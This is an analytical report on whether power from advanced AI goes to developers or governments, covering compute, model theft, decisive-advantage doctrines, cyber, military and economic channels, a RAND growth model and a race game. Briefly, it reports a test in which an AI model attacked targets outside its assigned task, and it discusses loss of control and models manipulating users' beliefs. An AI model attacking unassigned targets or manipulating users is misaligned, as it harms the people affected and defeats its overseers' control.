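# Whether strategic advantage from advanced AI goes to its builder or to the state

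## What would it mean for the advantage to go to the builder or to the state?

A frontier developer is a company or laboratory that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability of the day. The best-known are Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all private companies based in the United States. Governments expect such models to strengthen the countries that have them in war, intelligence work and the economy, and usually describe that strength as national. Yet companies train the models, run them on computers they own or rent, and employ most of the people who understand them. If advanced AI brings as much power as many in the industry predict, that power might go to the developer (the "builder"), to its home state (the government with legal authority over the developer, its staff and its data centres), or to a few people inside either. Rivals might also catch up so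 quickly that nobody holds it for long.

### What a developer possesses

A developer trains a model by running a learning procedure over very large amounts of data until the model performs well. This produces a file of numbers called the model weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough computers can run the model, whether or not they paid for the training. Most frontier developers keep their weights secret and sell access to the model over the internet, while some release "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone can download. The processing power needed to train and run a model is called compute, and it comes mostly from specialised chips, called GPUs, in large data centres.

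Owning weights is very different from owning compute. A thief can copy a file of weights and leave the original in place, so the owner may not notice. Buchanan and Collins (2025), in *The AI Grand Bargain*, explain that foreign intelligence services would want the file because it spares them the cost and time of training. (Both men worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, and Buchanan now advises AI companies, including Anthropic.) A data centre stays where it is, which gives the local government leverage over it. Buchanan and Collins worry that an unhappy host government in the Gulf could cut off power to data centres that American firms build there. The US government has the same leverage over data centres on its own soil.

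Model weights are of little use without compute, and a change in how models work has made compute even more important. *AI and International Security* (2026), by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a breakthrough in autumn 2024, when models that spent more processing power on reasoning before they answered did much better on difficult problems. A model can do many tasks at high reasoning effort that it fails at low effort. Two parties with identical weights can therefore have systems of quite different ability, and someone who steals the weights but is short of chips gets the weaker system.

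Who has the compute depends on whether one counts countries or owners. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15 percent, according to Adam Segal's Council on Foreign Relations article *The AI Balance of Power*. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* records that private owners hold most of the large-scale capacity worldwide, although public agencies can rent some of it through commercial cloud services. Pruet and colleagues suggest a measure that would capture the difference, Compute Mobilization Latency, which is the time between a government's decision to use computing for a national purpose and the capacity coming online. A country full of private data centres could do badly on this measure against a rival with fewer machines and closer ties between its computing and its armed forces.

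### Three claims that need separate evidence

Strategic advantage here means a superiority in military, economic or political means that lets its holder get outcomes others would resist. People who argue about AI and power often run together three claims:

- Advanced AI confers strategic advantage on those who have it.
- Whoever is first gets much more of that advantage than those who follow.
- Within the leading country, either the company or the government holds it.

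Pruet and colleagues use a thought experiment to support the claim that AI confers advantage at all. Suppose that by 2030 AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing by a factor of ten. A decade would then bring a century's worth of progress in the field, and missile submarines, which are valuable because they are hard to find, might become easy to find before the last of the US Navy's planned new class had put to sea. The authors do not present this as a forecast. They also concede that, as of February 2026, AI's output had not changed the foundations of a nation's power, either because AI was not capable enough or because nobody had found the right methods.

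Even if AI does change those foundations, it need not favour whoever is first. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares AI with industrialisation, which remade national power in waves over decades. In its account, a major innovation changes the value of existing assets, as railways did for countries rich in the materials for steel, so a state can gain from a technology because of what it already has. Buchanan and Collins point out that Britain and France invented the tank, but Germany was the first to master its use. The value of being first depends on the lead (the time by which one actor's best AI is ahead of another's) and on diffusion (the spread of a capability to others by imitation, purchase, publication or theft).

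How much a lead matters also depends on whether AI capabilities improve gradually as developers add resources or jump suddenly, a distinction Pruet and colleagues draw. With gradual improvement, a country slightly behind is slightly worse off, but with a jump, a small lead might bring a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate all rivals together. Their example of a jump is military planning. Some moves look attractive and turn out badly only several steps later. A side whose AI can reliably look that far ahead can set such traps, and an opponent whose AI can't look as far ahead cannot avoid them. Segal adds that the gap could also widen through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Neither route is established, and Pruet and colleagues note that many groups are not far behind the few that produce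 frontier models.

None of this settles whether the company or the government would be in charge. If the United States led China by a year, it would still be unclear whether the president or a chief executive could direct the leading model. A government could also take complete control of a developer and gain little if equivalent models were on sale abroad within months. The opinions on record lean towards the companies for now. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future* concludes that frontier laboratories have the most power and expertise and remain unaccountable to governments. Segal thinks there is no predictable balance between American firms and the state. These judgements are about who has the knowledge and the initiative today, and they do not show who would prevail in an open conflict between a company and the government.

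### Four ways to hold an advantage

A party "captures" a capability if it ends up controlling it or keeping the gains from it, whoever made it. It can do this in four ways: using the system, keeping the income from it, deciding who else may use it, and denying it to others. Different parties can capture the same capability in different ways. In a hypothetical case, a company trains a model that finds flaws in widely used software that could let intruders in and that the software's maker has not discovered. The company's government wants the model, and a rival state tries to copy it.

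Using the system means running it for one's own purposes. The company can look for flaws in its customers' programs and help to repair them. The home state's intelligence service can look for flaws in the programs that foreign ministries rely on and use them to break in. These two uses conflict, because once a flaw is repaired, no one can exploit it, including the home state's own spies. The more the company sells to defenders, the less useful the same model is to the intelligence service, even if the service has full access to it. Access alone is also not enough for use. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military assimilates it.

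The income is what customers pay, less what the service costs to run. In this case it goes to the company, while the home state collects tax and may also be a paying customer. Hospitals and banks with safer software may gain much more than they pay. If the rival state's copy is sold at a low price, the company's income shrinks even though its own model works as well as before. Pursuing income also does not necessarily serve the home state's security. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that different commercial strategies may produce more or less demand for safety and security among users.

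Whoever controls access to a model has power even without running it. The company might give access only to software makers. Its government might want to make that decision itself, and could seek the power to do so through legislation, export licences, or conditions on the company's federal contracts. Segal observes that firms could also use this power against governments, by cutting a weaker state off from data, compute or models in a dispute over tax or content rules.

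Denial means keeping others from getting an equivalent system by any route. The rival state can steal the weights, train a model of its own from published research, or ask the company's model large numbers of questions and train on the answers. The builder needs the state more for denial than for the other three ways, because a company can refuse suspicious customers and guard its network, but it has no intelligence service and cannot restrict the export of chips. Buchanan and Collins argue that the US government has cyber-defence capabilities that businesses cannot match, and that it should lend these to developers, warn them of foreign hacking and help them vet staff.

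Suppose the theft succeeds. The company still earns money and chooses its customers, within the law. The intelligence service still has its access. The rival state can now use the model as much as its chip supply allows, and neither the company nor its government can keep the model from anyone the rival shares it with. There would then be no single answer to whether the advantage went to the builder or to the state.

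### Why the question is new

Governments paid for most of the earlier technologies on which American power rests. Buchanan and Collins list nuclear weapons, space travel, stealth aircraft, personal computing and the internet as products of government programmes or heavy public funding. Private firms took part, as DuPont and General Electric did in the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, but the government set the goal. By contrast, capital markets now fund AI on a scale that once required government money. Buchanan and Collins attribute this to AI finding paying customers at once, whereas nuclear weapons and space flight had no immediate commercial use.

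The usual comparison, from Segal, sets about $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year against more than $109 billion of private AI investment in the United States in 2024. By Stanford HAI's count, private investment had risen to $285.9 billion in 2025. The gap is real, but the two figures measure different things. The private figure is money invested in AI companies, which they may spend on data centres, wages or advertising, while the federal figure covers only research and excludes defence. Stanford HAI's broader count of federal AI contracts and grants, which includes defence, comes to a little under $6 billion for 2024 and about $20.4 billion for 2013 to 2024.

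A closer match is OpenAI's spending on research and development, which was roughly $19 billion in 2025, according to audited figures that the Financial Times reported and that appear in The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026). That is nearly six times the federal government's non-defence AI research spending, and close to the total Stanford HAI could find in twelve years of federal AI contracts and grants.

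The state also made a substantial contribution. According to the Atlantic Council's *Artificial Intelligence Technology & Innovation*, the techniques behind today's models, deep learning and reinforcement learning, came out of federally funded academic laboratories. Private money paid for scaling them up, and public funding did not keep pace. In 2021 a national commission called for non-defence AI research funding to reach $16 billion by the 2025 fiscal year; CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb* compares that target with the $3.3 billion actually spent. The pattern is different in China, where private investment came to only $12.4 billion in 2025, but Stanford HAI cites an estimate that government funds put $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023.

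Pruet and colleagues think it plausible that private spending on advanced AI exceeds the military research budget of "nearly every country in the world". The United States is the exception. The Pentagon requested $343.7 billion for research, development and testing of all kinds for the 2027 fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026). That is more than all private AI investment in the United States in 2025, though most of the request has nothing to do with frontier models.

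The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) requests $46.0 billion for "sovereign" AI infrastructure, with government-owned computing at its core. *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (Edwards, 2026) quotes an official who described government-owned infrastructure as a way to "build the strategic advantage we need". If Congress funded this, the state would own a great deal of compute, but it would still need a model worth running on it, and companies currently have the best ones.

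### Which part of the state?

Congress may well not pay for the $46.0 billion, which is part of a $350 billion package that depends on reconciliation, a special procedure for passing budget bills. Senators who control defence spending were already doubtful in June 2026, according to *‘A terrible risk’* (Novelly, 2026). In November the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee said that a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). The Senate's alternative moves nearly $69 billion of the White House's priorities into the ordinary budget, and favours missile defence, drones and munitions.

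"The state" is a collection of institutions and officials who may want different things from the same technology. They already spend differently. By Stanford HAI's count, the Pentagon accounted for about 74 percent of the roughly $810 million in federal spending on AI contracts and similar agreements in 2024. AI grants came to about $5 billion that year, and nearly four-fifths of that money went through the health department and the National Science Foundation, which fund research. With the flaw-finding model, an intelligence service would want to keep some flaws open, while the agency that protects hospitals and power stations would want all of them closed.

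Even a single department can penalize a company while relying on its technology. After a dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a finding that bars a supplier's products from specified federal contracts on security grounds. Segal notes that the US military was then using Anthropic's model, Claude, to support its operations in Iran.

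## How do governments and developers expect advanced AI to confer power?

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic concerned a model already in use, but much of the argument over who should control AI is about systems that do not exist yet. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, and superintelligence would be far more capable than that. Many developers and some officials think whoever has such systems first could dominate everyone else.

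### The idea of a decisive advantage

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom first defined a "decisive strategic advantage" as one large enough to allow complete world domination. Readers looked for precedents in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of a chapter of the book. One reader proposed the Spanish conquests in the Americas, and others objected that the Spanish owed much of their success to disease and local allies. The same reader suggested the atomic bomb, which only the United States had in 1945. Grace answered that the United States might have used the bomb to dominate the world, but that a small group inside the bomb project would have found this hard.

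Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the idea to rivalry between countries in a 2024 essay series. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sets out the reasoning that he and others share. Recursive self-improvement widens the lead, because the leader's systems are also the best AI researchers. The leader then uses these systems to develop weapons and defences that outclass everyone else's, and can disarm its rivals with little loss to itself. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of "mere months could be decisive" if progress is fast enough, and that the advantage would hold even against a country with nuclear weapons. Each step depends on the one before, so if automated research speeds up progress only a little, the leader has a better product but no path to dominance.

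Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a more cautious version of the argument in a 2025 essay on export controls. He wrote that if only the United States and its allies had the best models, they might turn a temporary lead into a durable advantage, because AI can help build better AI. In an earlier pitch to investors, which TechCrunch reported, Anthropic applied similar reasoning to companies rather than countries. Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

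OpenAI's account is less definite. Pruet and colleagues expect AI to affect relations between states through military force, the resources behind national power and how well governments understand their rivals. They think a decisive advantage is possible but depends on unanswered technical questions, such as whether a country with ten times its adversary's computing power could make scientific discoveries decisively faster. They also observe that models' abilities in mathematics, coding and writing have tended to improve together. If that continues, the group that reaches one important threshold first will probably reach many first.

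### What governments say

American officials and advisers talk mostly about winning. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. It also quotes President Trump, who proclaimed in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisted that the United States was ahead of China and everyone else. Company leaders use similar language. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in August 2026 that the United States needed to speed up American innovation and slow its rivals.

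The most detailed plan came from a private Washington group, the Special Competitive Studies Project, in January 2025. Its memo, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), urged the president to start several Manhattan-style programmes at once, including an AI cluster on a military base under a general's command. It asked for options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that rivals turned against the United States, and promised "dominance for the next century". But it did not settle who would hold that power within the country, and listed nationalisation and the roles of government and the private sector among the matters still to clarify.

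Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, said in a 2025 speech, *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, that AGI could bring a "decisive and potentially permanent strategic advantage". He feared that belief in such an advantage would tempt governments into preventive war, and he called for a treaty with China alongside military preparations.

China's government also wants to lead in AI. The Special Competitive Studies Project cites Xi Jinping's goal of world leadership by 2030 and names two Beijing institutes that openly pursue AGI. It judged in 2025 that China was better organised than the United States to adopt AI and build infrastructure for it. Rendall and colleagues nevertheless conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Both can be true, because a government can want the world's best AI industry without believing that the first country to reach superintelligence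 will dominate all the others.

### Dominance, loss of control or ordinary technology

Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three doctrines. Under the "dominance" doctrine, the first actor to build superintelligence can stop every other AI programme, by threat or by force. Proponents of the "extinction" doctrine mostly agree about how fast AI will advance, but think the builder would lose control of the system and humanity would then die out or permanently lose its power. Under the "replacement" doctrine, AI is a more ordinary technology that may take over most human work, but states, markets and the military balance continue in recognisable form.

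These doctrines stem from disagreements about whether AI progress will accelerate sharply once AI does the research, and whether people could control the resulting AI. Someone who expects both has reason to expect a human winner, but someone who expects acceleration without control should expect neither the builder nor the state to hold the advantage. Without the acceleration, the contest looks more like earlier industrial competition, where skill in using a technology matters a great deal.

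The doctrines classify arguments better than people, because one person can make arguments that fit several doctrines. Amadori and colleagues cite Amodei under dominance for his remark about a durable advantage, and under replacement for an essay in which AI defeats most diseases while the economy survives. He has also put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent, counting human misuse and conflict as well as model failures. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. A developer who says that AI will make democracies dominant may also take other futures seriously.

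### Cyber operations

Claims that AI will bring dominance are hard to test as a whole, but the separate ways AI could bring power are easier to examine. In cyber operations, a model finds software flaws and writes the code to exploit them, and the attacker can then copy secrets or, in a crisis, shut down communications or electricity. In the strongest versions of the dominance argument, such an attack leaves a country unable to retaliate.

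Tests have already found much of this capability. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The model completed a simulated supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through a supplier they trust, in 29.2 percent of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Nobody had asked the models to attack, and the targets were outside the assigned task. The increase in ability is large, but commanders need weapons that attack only the targets they choose. Success in a simulation also does not prove that the model could break into a well-defended military network.

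A country can defend its nuclear command system by "air-gapping" it, which means physically separating it from outside networks. An attacker would then have to reach the people who run the system. The political scientist James Fearon describes this defence in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues.

A developer could carry out a cyber intrusion with its own staff, model and data centres, but this would usually be illegal. It would also gain little strategically from causing a blackout of a few hours in a foreign capital, whereas an army could use that time to move troops. A company acting alone would get more use from stolen information, especially about a competitor's models.

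### Weapons and scientific research

AI could speed up both AI research and the sciences behind weapons. Most published measurements cover AI research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised this work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

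OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed human intervention. Both companies were measuring themselves, and neither figure measures how fast research is moving. A laboratory could hand a quarter of its research to AI and move only somewhat faster if the remaining work limited its speed.

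The submarine example from Pruet and colleagues builds on ongoing research. A metal hull slightly disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and scientists have long used AI to try to separate this disturbance from background noise. Superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance, make exceptionally sensitive detectors, but they work only at very low temperatures. If AI helped find one that worked at higher temperatures, navies could deploy such detectors widely. Russia and three NATO countries rely on hidden submarines for nuclear deterrence. As of February 2026, nobody had confirmed such a breakthrough.

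Experts disagree about how much AI will speed up science. Pruet and colleagues cite Microsoft's chief executive, who wants to fit 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25. They contrast him with the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who warn that AI can produce good predictions from a wrong theory and so keep researchers attached to that theory for longer. By early 2026, few studies had measured AI's effect on the pace of science.

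Scientists can rarely try ten thousand solutions to a difficult problem. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) suggests that AI could change this, and that strategic advantage may then depend less on scarce experts and more on computing and energy. That would favour the companies that own most of the data centres. These companies can do AI research on their own, but one that designs a submarine detector needs a navy to test it against real submarines and a government to decide where to deploy it.

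### Military production

A better weapon design gives a country little military power until someone builds the weapon in large numbers, so the dominance argument often includes robots. AI would automate factories, the factories would build more robots, and output would grow far beyond what human workers could manage. Aschenbrenner imagines robot factories producing thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile, along with billions of drones.

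This channel has the weakest evidence of the five, because almost all of it is forecasts about robots that do not yet exist. *Against racing to AGI* (Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) discusses the view that military strength depends mainly on having many of the most important weapons, such as drones. On that view, comparatively slow progress in robotics is a reason to doubt that AI will soon let one country outproduce the rest.

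Fearon adds that more intelligence does not remove the organisational work. If an AI system worked out how to make drone swarms fight extremely well, people would still have to build factories and settle many small production questions. The armed forces would then have to decide who commands the swarms, how to train the operators and which existing programmes to cut. The people involved want different things and know things that they do not share. An AI system could advise on all of this, but it could not make the generals and suppliers agree.

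A defence ministry already has the authority to buy weapons and order soldiers to use them, while a developer has no such authority and would also need manufacturers, raw materials and a buyer. Of the five channels, this one gives the state its clearest advantage over the builder.

### Economic growth

AI could also strengthen a country by making it richer. If software and robots did more of the work, output would rise, and the government could tax or borrow more to pay for its armed forces. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts that Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half of the participants gave at least even odds that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Pruet and colleagues cite a model from the research group Epoch AI in which world productivity doubles in three years, assuming that AGI needs a training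 run only 2,500 times larger than the largest so far. These are opinions and projections, not measurements of past growth.

A company would have to grow enormously before it held world power. In the 2014 discussion of Bostrom's book, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered a project with a budget of a billion dollars. Even a 10,000-fold increase in productivity would leave it with only a modest fraction of world output, and a 1,000-fold increase would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. Christiano made an exception for the case where AI research suddenly became the most valuable activity in the world. A company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources could then hold 90 percent, because everyone would value its existing assets far more highly.

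A rich country may be unable to coerce a poor one. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy and about 2 percent of China's population. Its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, and the United States, despite its wealth, has not persuaded it to give them up. Doubling the American economy with AI would not change this. The growth would still matter in trade and in contests with states that have no nuclear weapons, but a government would first have to collect the money and choose to spend it on power.

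### Persuasion and intelligence work

Governments spend heavily on learning rivals' intentions and on influencing what people believe. Pruet and colleagues report that AI can now forecast world events about as accurately as experts. A system that combined many such inferences might reconstruct a private cabinet discussion from public information.

Advanced AI might also rediscover technical secrets. British intelligence invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange coded messages without first agreeing on a secret key, and kept it secret for years. Academics later invented it independently and published it. A capable AI system could likewise discover a rival's military secret by solving the same problem independently. It is unknown whether current models can do this with well-guarded secrets.

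A developer could sell an AI forecasting system to anyone, but an intelligence agency has intercepted messages and satellite images that companies cannot buy. The agency would also need officials to believe the system's forecasts, and political leaders might ignore an accurate one, as they have ignored accurate forecasts made by people.

Developers could use AI to influence opinion without an army or a broadcaster, because they already have an audience. Roughly one person in ten worldwide was using large AI models by early 2026, according to Pruet and colleagues, and a company could influence them by adjusting the answers its model gives. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has predicted that AI will be capable of superhuman persuasion "well before" it is superhuman in general intelligence. However, users who noticed the manipulation could switch to a competitor.

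AI's power to persuade may also give little advantage to whoever leads in AI. Fearon expects small groups to use AI for campaigns that spread distrust and weaken a society's ability to act together. Models much weaker than the best are enough for this, and he notes that such campaigns already work without much help from AI. They could leave a state worse off even if it has the world's leading laboratories.

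### Would better technology decide a war?

The 1991 Gulf War shows how much a technological lead can achieve. The US-led coalition had guided weapons, better sensors and early stealth aircraft. It destroyed much of the Iraqi army in about 100 hours of ground war. Roughly 300 coalition troops died, while Iraq lost tens of thousands. But the coalition's aim was to free Kuwait, and it stopped with Saddam Hussein still in power.

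Most wars are limited in this sense. A government commits a fraction of its resources to a particular aim, and gives up if the aim no longer seems worth it. The United States had an economy more than a thousand times the size of its opponent's in Afghanistan, and far better weapons of every kind. Yet it withdrew in 2021 after twenty years, and the Taliban returned to power. Better AI might have found more Taliban fighters, but it would not have made American voters care more about Afghanistan.

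Defenders of the dominance view can answer that if robots did the fighting, fewer soldiers would die and voters would have less reason to object. Several of the experts whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed warned of such "riskless warfare". This answer has some force when the aim is to destroy something, but less when the aim is to govern a hostile population for years, because that requires people to cooperate with the new authorities. The limited-war objection therefore weakens the claim that superior AI wins wars in general, but it does not rule out a sudden attack that leaves the enemy unable to respond.

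Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to such an attack. To disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, the attacker would have to destroy its submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at nearly the same moment. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and Fearon points out that nobody could rehearse them. A leader would be risking cities on an AI system's estimate that he could not check. Missile defence might not protect those cities either, because an enemy might smuggle in a small bomb beforehand. Fearon admits that his argument would fail if AI made targeted mind control possible, but otherwise he expects nuclear powers to remain vulnerable to each other.

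He compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can outbid one with better technology. This argument gives good reason to doubt the strongest claims about dominance over China or Russia, but it is much less reassuring for countries without nuclear weapons.

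Governments may act on the fear of a decisive advantage even if Fearon is right. Pruet and colleagues explain that a country slightly behind loses more by attacking than by waiting, unless it expects a sudden jump in its rival's AI to leave it helpless. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect a state that fears this to consider sabotage, or even missile strikes on its rival's facilities. It could also steal the leading model, which they think current security cannot prevent. Such efforts would make the developer's data centres military targets.

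### What a company could do without the state

A developer can use AI to speed up its own research, and it can reach the public through its products. It also has the technical means to break into foreign networks, though not the legal right. These activities need only a model, computers and a fairly small staff, so a company could in principle gain power from them before its government understood what had changed. But to build a drone army, a developer would need factories, land, suppliers and soldiers, and the government would notice long before the army was ready.

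A company also depends on the state to protect what it has. Developers have no missile defences for their data centres, and their property rights last only as long as a government enforces them. Christiano thought an economically dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets "confiscated by force" than to seize the world's resources. He was less sure this would hold for a company whose AI improved so suddenly that everyone else was unprepared.

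## Does a lead in AI last long enough to matter?

A company or country gains little from a lead in AI if rivals catch up before it uses that lead. The leader can use its AI to get further ahead, for example by speeding up its research or earning money to buy more chips. Followers can catch up by reading the leader's published research, hiring its staff, copying its products or stealing its model weights.

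A simple equation captures this. Let G be the gap between leader and follower, f the rate at which the lead feeds on itself, and d the rate at which followers catch up:

dG/dt = (f − d)G

The following numbers are invented for illustration. If f is 0.5 and d is 1.5 a year, the gap halves in about eight months. If the rates are swapped, the gap doubles in the same time. Over three years, a gap of 10 would shrink to about 0.5 in the first case and grow to about 200 in the second.

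A lead of any size grows if f is larger than d and shrinks if d is larger. People who agree about who is ahead today can therefore disagree about whether the lead matters.

### The RAND model of two economies

At RAND, an American research organisation, Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, worked out a fuller version of this idea. His model has two competing economies, a leader and a follower, in a world where AGI can do any work that people do. He tracks four gaps between them:

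- technology (x), or how good each side's AI is
- deployment (z), or how much work each side has AI doing
- hardware (h), or how much computing each side has to run its AI
- capital (k), or how many other machines and buildings each side has per person

Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio. Zero means that the two sides are equal, 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means that it has a hundred times as much. Together they produce the gap in income per person:

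y = 0.3k + 0.7(x + z)

The 0.3 is roughly capital's usual share of income in developed economies. At the start, the leader enjoys a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, when it gains ground for reasons outside the model, such as better research organisations or lighter regulation. Once the head start has faded, three equations govern what happens (the notation here is slightly simplified):

- dx/dt = rx + β × (the smaller of z and h)
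- dz/dt = ρx − uz − τ × (any excess of z over h)
- dh/dt = μy − vh

The technology equation contains the simple gap equation from above, with r in place of f − d. If r is positive, the leader's AI helps it improve the technology faster than the follower can catch up. If r is negative, knowledge spreads fast enough that the gap tends to close. The β term adds learning from use. An economy that uses AI widely collects data and experience that improve the technology, but only from systems it has the hardware to run.

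In the deployment equation, better technology makes AI easier to deploy (ρ), while the follower gradually adopts it too (u). A shortage of hardware holds the leader back (τ). In the hardware equation, economic gains feed back into hardware because a richer economy can spend more on chips and data centres (μ), although the follower's own building reduces the leader's advantage (v).

### When a temporary lead becomes permanent

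Sytsma calls it a "decisive economic advantage" when these feedbacks widen the gaps faster than the follower can close them. A positive r, which corresponds to recursive self-improvement, is enough to cause this. In this model, any lead then grows, however small.

A lead can also grow when r is negative and technology spreads to the follower. If hardware is plentiful, this happens when βρ is larger than u multiplied by the size of r. Deployment then improves the technology, and the technology increases deployment, faster than copying and imitation reduce both advantages. In one of Sytsma's examples, the technology and deployment gaps would each shrink by about 20 percent a year on their own, so the product of the two rates is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. But β and ρ are both 0.9, so βρ is 0.81 and the lead grows. In another example, where AI progress has stalled, the product of the two rates is 0.0625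 and βρ is only 0.005, so the follower catches up.

A hardware shortage can help the leader and hold back the follower. The leader uses its higher income to buy more hardware, runs more AI on it, learns from this and becomes richer. When capital adjusts quickly, this loop widens the income gap if βμ is greater than (v − μ)|r|. The shortage then protects the leader, because the follower cannot afford to build the hardware it lacks. Slow investment in other capital usually delays this widening but does not prevent it.

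### How much the simulations show

Nobody knows the true values of these rates, and Sytsma says that β and ρ have no empirical precedent. He therefore ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. In about half the runs (2,024), the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In about a fifth, the two economies moved back towards equality.

A longer head start hardly affected whether the gap grew, but it made a very large gap more likely. When capital adjusted quickly, 45.8 percent of runs with a three-month head start reached a hundredfold gap, compared with 62.0 percent of runs with a two-year head start.

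These percentages depend heavily on the range chosen for r, so they shouldn't be read as odds for the real world. Sytsma drew r evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, so AI progress fed on itself from the beginning in about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs. All of those runs must diverge in this model, and 1,942 reached the hundredfold gap. Of the remaining 1,500 or so, more than half converged and 82, about one in twenty, reached the hundredfold gap.

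The upper limit of that range depends on several assumptions. Sytsma starts from an estimate that progress in AI software is equivalent to doubling the available computing every six months. He then assumes that automated research would make this four times faster, that half of the software progress matters for the technology gap, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader after others have copied what they can. Multiplying these together gives about 0.5. The last assumption matters most to a developer or government that hopes to stay ahead, and he chose it for simplicity. If rivals copied nearly everything, the upper limit would be close to zero. The companies' measurements of automated AI research don't show how much rivals would copy, because they only cover work inside one laboratory.

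Even with self-improving AI, the income gap took about ten years on average to reach a hundredfold. In the runs that diverged without reaching a hundredfold gap, the leader was only about 30 percent richer after 20 years. Sytsma counts these runs as decisive because the gap is growing, but few governments would feel helpless against a rival that was 30 percent richer.

He also tested whether a follower could stop a leader that was already five times richer. One policy combined tight controls on computing with limits on the leader's supply chains. At medium strength, it prevented the hundredfold gap in 67.5 percent of cases without self-improving AI, but in only 6.2 percent of cases with it. Limiting the leader's sales and influence in other countries did much less. Acting early generally helped more than acting forcefully later.

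The model leaves out much that could change the outcome, including AI systems that disobey their operators, changes in the feedback rates, and trade in goods, alliances or war between the two economies. If people remain useful alongside AI, the feedback through deployment is weaker, at least until AI does most of the work. Sytsma does not claim that the richer economy could coerce the poorer one. His results support the conclusion that a short lead can become permanent if advances in AI speed up further AI research and the leader keeps enough of the benefit.

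### The race as a game between two countries

Governments have to act on their beliefs about whether a lead in AI will last long enough to matter. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), uses game theory to analyze when two countries would race. In the model, both countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that takes resources away from reducing risks, and exactly one of them develops AGI first.

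The winner receives a benefit A, and the other country receives B, the value of adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. A country that keeps to the baseline pace while the other accelerates has a lower chance, q. If either country accelerates, both suffer a harm c, which stands for dangers such as losing control of the AI, misuse or war.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that A is 10, B is 2 and q is 25 percent. The table gives a country's expected payoff when the shared cost is small and when it is larger.

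| What the country and its rival do | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 6 | 6 |
| The country accelerates alone | 7 | 5 |
| The rival accelerates alone | 3 | 1 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |

When c is 1, a country does better by accelerating, whether its rival holds back (7 instead of 6) or accelerates (5 instead of 3). Both countries therefore accelerate and get 5 each, although they could have had 6 each by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 3, a country does best to make the same choice it expects its rival to make, so this is a coordination game. It has two Nash equilibria, meaning outcomes in which neither country can do better by changing its own choice alone. In one, both hold back, and in the other, both accelerate.

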